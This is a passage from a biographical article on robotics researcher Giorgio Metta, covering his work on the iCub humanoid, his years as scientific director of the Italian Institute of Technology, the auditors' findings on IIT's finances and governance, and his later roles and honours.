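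Camoriano and colleagues pooled images from all the recording sessions, so their scores do not measure how well the program would do on a day with different light. Metta had said in his lecture that the iCub recognised objects slightly less well on days it had not trained on. The test also used stored images instead of a robot learning live. *Tell me what this is* (2020) reported a robot that learned 22 categories of objects from a few examples each and recognised them about 90% of the time, but the objects and conditions were different, so the results cannot be compared directly.

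### Posts, colleagues and the "father of the iCub"

Metta, by then an assistant professor at Genoa, became a senior researcher at IIT in 2006. From 2012 to 2019 he directed the iCub Facility, the IIT department of about 100 people that built and maintained the robots and did research with them. Over the same years he was also a part-time (20%) professor of cognitive robotics at the University of Plymouth in England.

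Plymouth already had a connection with the robot, since Manuel Lopes, who co-wrote the 2010 iCub paper, gave it as his affiliation. But the studies of the safety margin and of object learning both list Metta under IIT alone, so neither is evidence of what he did at Plymouth.

Newspapers have called him the "father of the iCub", and he has a good claim to much of the credit. His research with Sandini and Konczak on reaching was among RobotCub's stated starting points. He was one of the project's three coordinators and continued to lead the robot's development long after European funding ended. He was also first author on the main paper about the robot.

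Many people contributed to the design, though. Nikos Tsagarakis of IIT was lead author of the paper on the body. The Lisbon group, including José Santos-Victor and Alexandre Bernardino, worked on the head and on the software that directs the robot's attention. Different groups built prototypes of the head, hands and legs, and the work was so dispersed that it broke down when the parts had to fit together. Telerobot's engineers then took over the integration and checking, and a specialist company made the control electronics.

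At IIT, Lorenzo Natale developed much of the software, including YARP, and worked on vision. Francesco Nori specialised in controlling whole-body movement, and Daniele Pucci in balance and walking. Chiara Bartolozzi worked on touch and on event-driven sensors, which reduce computation by sending a signal only when something changes. Von Hofsten and his Uppsala colleague Kerstin Rosander contributed their knowledge of infants, and Fadiga contributed his knowledge of the brain.

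Calling Metta the "father" of the iCub is therefore misleading if it means he invented it. Sandini, his doctoral supervisor and fellow coordinator, has at least as strong a claim to the original idea. Metta's distinctive contribution was to hold the project together for more than a decade. In the 2015 lecture he credited the work to "the iCub team" because there were too many people to name.

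## Directing IIT's research, 2012 to 2026

While he ran the iCub Facility, Metta also took on a growing share of IIT's management. He handled its relations with funders and its international relations, and in that role sat on the board of euRobotics, the European robotics association. He probably did this work from 2012 to 2016, but IIT's *Scientific Director*, his official biography, gives no dates, and Regione Valle d'Aosta's *Ami de la Vallée d'Aoste Giorgio Metta* treats it as part of his next post, deputy scientific director. He held that post from 2016 to 2019, when he succeeded Roberto Cingolani as scientific director.

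### Who decides at IIT

IIT is a private foundation that the Italian state created in 2003 and still largely pays for. The ministries for research and for the economy supervise it. Italy's court of auditors, the Corte dei conti, reports to parliament on IIT's finances every year. The report on 2024 (Corte dei conti, 2025) describes how the institute works.

A board of fifteen unpaid members from science, business and civil society approves the strategy and the budget and makes the main appointments. The prime minister and two other ministers chose the first three members, those three chose the other twelve, and the board has filled its own vacancies since. An Executive Committee manages the institute. Its five members are the president, the scientific director and three people the board appoints.

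The Corte dei conti says in one passage that the scientific director carries out the Executive Committee's decisions, and in another that he defines the foundation's strategy. These descriptions do not quite agree, but the procedure for IIT's multi-year plan suggests that he shares the power to set strategy. According to the court's report on 2022 (Corte dei conti, 2024), the Executive Committee draws up the plan, the board approves it and the director is responsible for carrying it out. He therefore helps to shape the plan as one of five committee members, but cannot adopt it alone.

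He has more direct authority over the research itself. He supervises about 80 research groups in robotics, nanomaterials, life sciences and computation, and coordinates the administration that supports them. He can propose openings for new group leaders, and a scientific advisory committee gives its opinion on the proposals. Each group has its own leader, and the laboratories have enough autonomy to do much of their own purchasing.

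The board sets the director's objectives each year and judges whether he has met them. IIT paid Metta €238,800 before tax in 2024, including a bonus of €38,800. He had met all his objectives for 2023, but IIT cut the bonus by 3% because the institute as a whole had scored 97%.

This division of powers makes it hard to say which changes at IIT are Metta's. In its plan for 2024 to 2029, IIT gives artificial intelligence a central place in all its research groups and promises more support for curiosity-driven basic research. IIT also reorganised the department that brings its inventions to market, on the advice of an evaluation committee. The court attributes neither change to Metta personally, but it says that in 2022 he reorganised the offices that report directly to him and the powers delegated to them.

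### Succeeding Cingolani

Cingolani, a physicist, had led IIT's research since its early years and called himself the institute's "father". He and Metta had co-written *Umani e umanoidi* ("Humans and Humanoids", 2015). In his farewell speech, which IIT published, he said he wanted to hand over to someone younger and that an institution suffers when people identify it with one person. He challenged the staff to prove that IIT's success had not been a one-off.

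To find a successor, IIT set up a committee of two board members and six outside experts. According to IIT, the experts were Roberto Car of Princeton, Oussama Khatib of Stanford, Adriano Aguzzi of the University of Zurich, Francesco Stellacci of EPFL in Lausanne, Paolo Lugli, who headed the University of Bolzano, and Francesco Sette, who headed the ESRF research centre in Grenoble. After the committee finished its work, the board voted unanimously for Metta. IIT's announcement does not include the number of candidates or the board's reasons for choosing him.

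IIT said that Metta would serve from 1 January 2020 until 2024 and that Cingolani would stay until the end of 2019, but Metta started four months early. On 10 July 2019, VareseNews' *Leonardo “arruola” i supercervelli* reported that Cingolani was joining Leonardo, the Italian aerospace and defence company, as chief technology and innovation officer. BizJournal Liguria later reported that Metta, aged 49, had just begun a four-year term.

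Metta took office on 1 September 2019, according to the Corte dei conti. His age and the end of his deputy post in 2019 would fit either version of the date, since he turned 50 in mid-January 2020. The plan probably changed because Cingolani took a new job.

The board reappointed Metta on 12 July 2023, for a term from 1 September 2023 to 31 August 2027. He was still in office in June 2026. IIT's rules allow a scientific director two renewals, so he could serve a third term, until 2031.

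### Money and staff

The two reports by the Corte dei conti cover the third full year of Metta's directorship and the fifth.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People, including doctoral students | 1,907 | 1,888 |
| Doctoral students | 435 | 318 |
| Share of people paid from the state grant | 66.5% | 61.3% |
| State grant, after compulsory repayments | €91.3 million | €101.3 million |
| Operating costs | €152.1 million | €166.0 million |
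| New research projects with companies | 71 | 58 |
| Joint laboratories with outside partners | 21 | 15 |
| Start-ups launched since IIT began | 33 | 37 |

The total number of people hardly changed, but outside money paid for 730 of them in 2024, up from 639 in 2022. Much of that money was also public. In 2024 IIT recorded €54.1 million in research funding from outside its annual grant, including €22.7 million from the European Commission. The court counts only IIT's income from selling services as its own, and that was €6.1 million.

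Part of the outside funding is also temporary. At the end of 2024, projects under Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan were worth €97.6 million to IIT, spread over several years. By the following June, the institute had paid out €37.9 million on them and received €26.9 million. Parliament cut the annual state grant from €103.6 million in 2024, before repayments, to €87.8 million for 2025 to 2027. IIT ended 2024 with a surplus of €10.4 million and had also set aside part of that year's grant for later years.

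The economy minister wants research foundations such as IIT to depend less on the state. In May 2024 he set targets for AI4Industry, a new research foundation, to match its state funding with outside income within three years and to exceed it with income from industry alone within five. He said the other government-supervised research foundations would gradually have to meet the same standard. IIT is far from meeting that standard. In 2024 its outside research funding and sales of services together came to about 60% of its state grant, and its new research contracts with companies were worth €11.2 million.

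IIT's record on patents is better. At the end of 2024 it held 440 active patent families, each covering one invention, and was among Italy's ten largest applicants for European patents. In a 2025 study quoted by the Corte dei conti, the Bank of Italy took that ranking partly as a sign of how few large Italian companies can afford research. Licences brought IIT only €473,000 in 2024.

Many of the researchers have little job security. Of the 1,570 people who worked for IIT in 2024, not counting doctoral students, 773 were on renewable "collaboration" contracts rather than employed. The standard career path lasts eleven years: three as a doctoral student, five as a postdoc and three as a researcher. In 2024 the scientists on these contracts proposed a different legal status, and IIT was still considering it when the court reported in November 2025.

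### The auditors' criticisms

The court's most persistent complaint is about travel. Spending on trips by the scientific director and research staff rose by 9.1% in 2024, to €4.47 million, after a similar rise the year before. This total covers the institute's whole research side, so it does not measure Metta's own travel. Trips by members of the governing bodies cost about €90,000, down 38%.

IIT had tightened its travel rules in July 2023. It brought back a summary report on trips by people who approve their own travel, specified which train classes they could use, and required formal permission for some journeys. Costs kept rising, and the court told the institute to check whether the measures were working.

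The court also asked IIT to watch the cost of its governance now that the state was giving it less money. Payments to the governing bodies rose by 31% in 2024, to about €430,000, mainly because a change in the law let IIT pay officials who were already drawing pensions. Metta's pay fell slightly. The court objected that IIT had recorded its general counsel's fee of €211,572 under legal and notarial expenses, although much of the job is the institute's ordinary business.

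The court was less critical of IIT's purchasing. IIT awarded about 60% of the value of its contracts directly, without an open competition, through more than 12,000 purchases averaging about €3,400 each. The court found that these purchases complied with the law and attributed their high number to the nature of research and the independence of the laboratories, but it reminded IIT to rotate its suppliers.

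Another problem was largely outside IIT's control. In 2024 the institute was rewriting its internal regulations to match how it worked, a change its auditors considered necessary. On 10 July, the day before the board was due to approve the new structure, the economy ministry asked for changes to the founding statute first. More than a year later the revision was still unfinished.

In September 2022 Italy's anti-corruption authority objected that IIT had not submitted a required transparency form. IIT replied the following month that the transparency rules did not apply to it, because no public body appoints its board, which chooses its own members. The economy ministry agreed in 2023. IIT has nevertheless adopted some anti-corruption measures voluntarily and publishes the court's reports on its website.

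### Generative Bionics

Generative Bionics, one of the four start-ups that IIT accredited in 2024, builds humanoid robots. It began in IIT's Center for Robotics and Intelligent Systems in Genoa. Its registered name was Physical-AI, after a recent term for AI that senses and acts through a body.

A 2015 law lets IIT found companies or take shares in them if its two supervising ministries approve or raise no objection within sixty days. It can spend up to 10% of its annual state grant on this. By the end of 2024, IIT's start-ups had raised about €150 million in total, but their annual sales were only €4.5 million.

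The public face of Generative Bionics is Daniele Pucci, who had worked on the iCub's balance and walking. In *Tutti i record di GENE.01*, Lopes (2026) interviewed him for the news agency LaPresse about the company's humanoid, GENE.01, which has a "multisensory" skin. The headline calls him the robot's "papà", much as newspapers had called Metta the father of the iCub.

Metta was less directly involved. He had led the iCub project, on which Pucci gained experience with humanoids, and was head of research at IIT when the company emerged. He also sat on the Executive Committee that approved new guidelines for IIT's shareholdings in May 2024, though these applied to all its start-ups. Neither the Corte dei conti nor his IIT biography lists him as a founder or director of Generative Bionics.

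He has also promoted IIT's humanoids abroad. In June 2024 he and his colleagues took one of them, ergoCub, to the Italian embassy in Washington, where it greeted guests at a national day reception.

### Advisory and company roles

In 2018, before he became director, Metta was one of three Italian representatives at a G7 forum on artificial intelligence, on behalf of the Ministry of Economic Development. The ministry later appointed him to a panel on AI, and he co-wrote Italy's strategic agenda on the subject. His biography does not give the agenda's date or identify the parts he wrote.

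He also coordinated IIT's part in two of the ministry's "competence centres", ARTES 4.0 and START 4.0, which belonged to a national plan to modernise industry. He sat on the board of ARTES 4.0 and the executive board of START 4.0 until October 2023. He was also a visiting professor at the University of Manchester from 2020 to 2021, during his early years as director.

By February 2025 he was on the boards of Gefran, which makes industrial sensors and automation equipment, and Industrie De Nora, which makes electrodes and water-treatment systems. He also advised A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, and sat on the technical board of RINA, a certification and engineering company based in Genoa. IIT does not give starting dates for any of these roles.

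Metta also sat on the board of RAISE, a recovery-plan project in which IIT takes part. Such roles can help a research institute find partners, but they can also create conflicts of interest. The Corte dei conti reports that IIT's compliance office checks its staff's outside activities for these conflicts, but does not discuss individual cases.

### Recent public positions

In June 2026 Metta told Sky TG24, the Italian news channel, that AI should learn from experience, as children do, an idea close to the one behind his doctorate. He also discussed investment in Europe and said he was worried about losing the technological race. In November 2025 he had predicted that humanoid robots would reach factories within five years. That forecast cannot be judged until 2030, and it came from the head of an institute that had recently launched a humanoid company. It also leaves open how many robots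 there would be and what they would do, which matters more to industry than when the first ones arrive.

In his book *Inventare il futuro. Come vivremo nel 2100* ("Inventing the Future: How We Will Live in 2100"), also from 2026, Metta takes a longer and calmer view. According to the journalist Luca De Biase, who reviewed it that June, Metta argues that so-called technological revolutions grow out of scientific discoveries that people must first understand and adopt. He expects the world of 2100 to have solved many of today's problems, starting with the health of people and the planet, and he does not expect work to run out. This view is compatible with his worry about Europe, because a technology may take decades to spread and still make most of its money for the countries that developed it first.

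### Honours

Metta's main personal honour is the title Ami de la Vallée d'Aoste ("Friend of the Aosta Valley"), from the government of the Aosta Valley, a region in north-western Italy. The citation is undated, but it describes his Manchester post as over and was online by April 2026, so he probably received the title between 2021 and 2026.

The Regione Valle d'Aosta honoured Metta above all for his contribution to research in the valley, though it also mentioned the iCub. He had supported the genome research project 5000genomi and a centre for personalised medicine. These led to the opening of IIT's twelfth outpost, which works on clinical and computational genomics.

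The only award on Metta's IIT staff profile is the 2018 KUKA Innovation Award, which the German robot maker gave to a team. The profile lists eleven winners. Metta is tenth, after Wansoo Kim, Marta Lorenzini and others, and Arash Ajoudani is last. IIT has also won recognition as an institution, including second place in a 2022 European award for bringing robotics research to market, which the Corte dei conti credits to the institute rather than its director.
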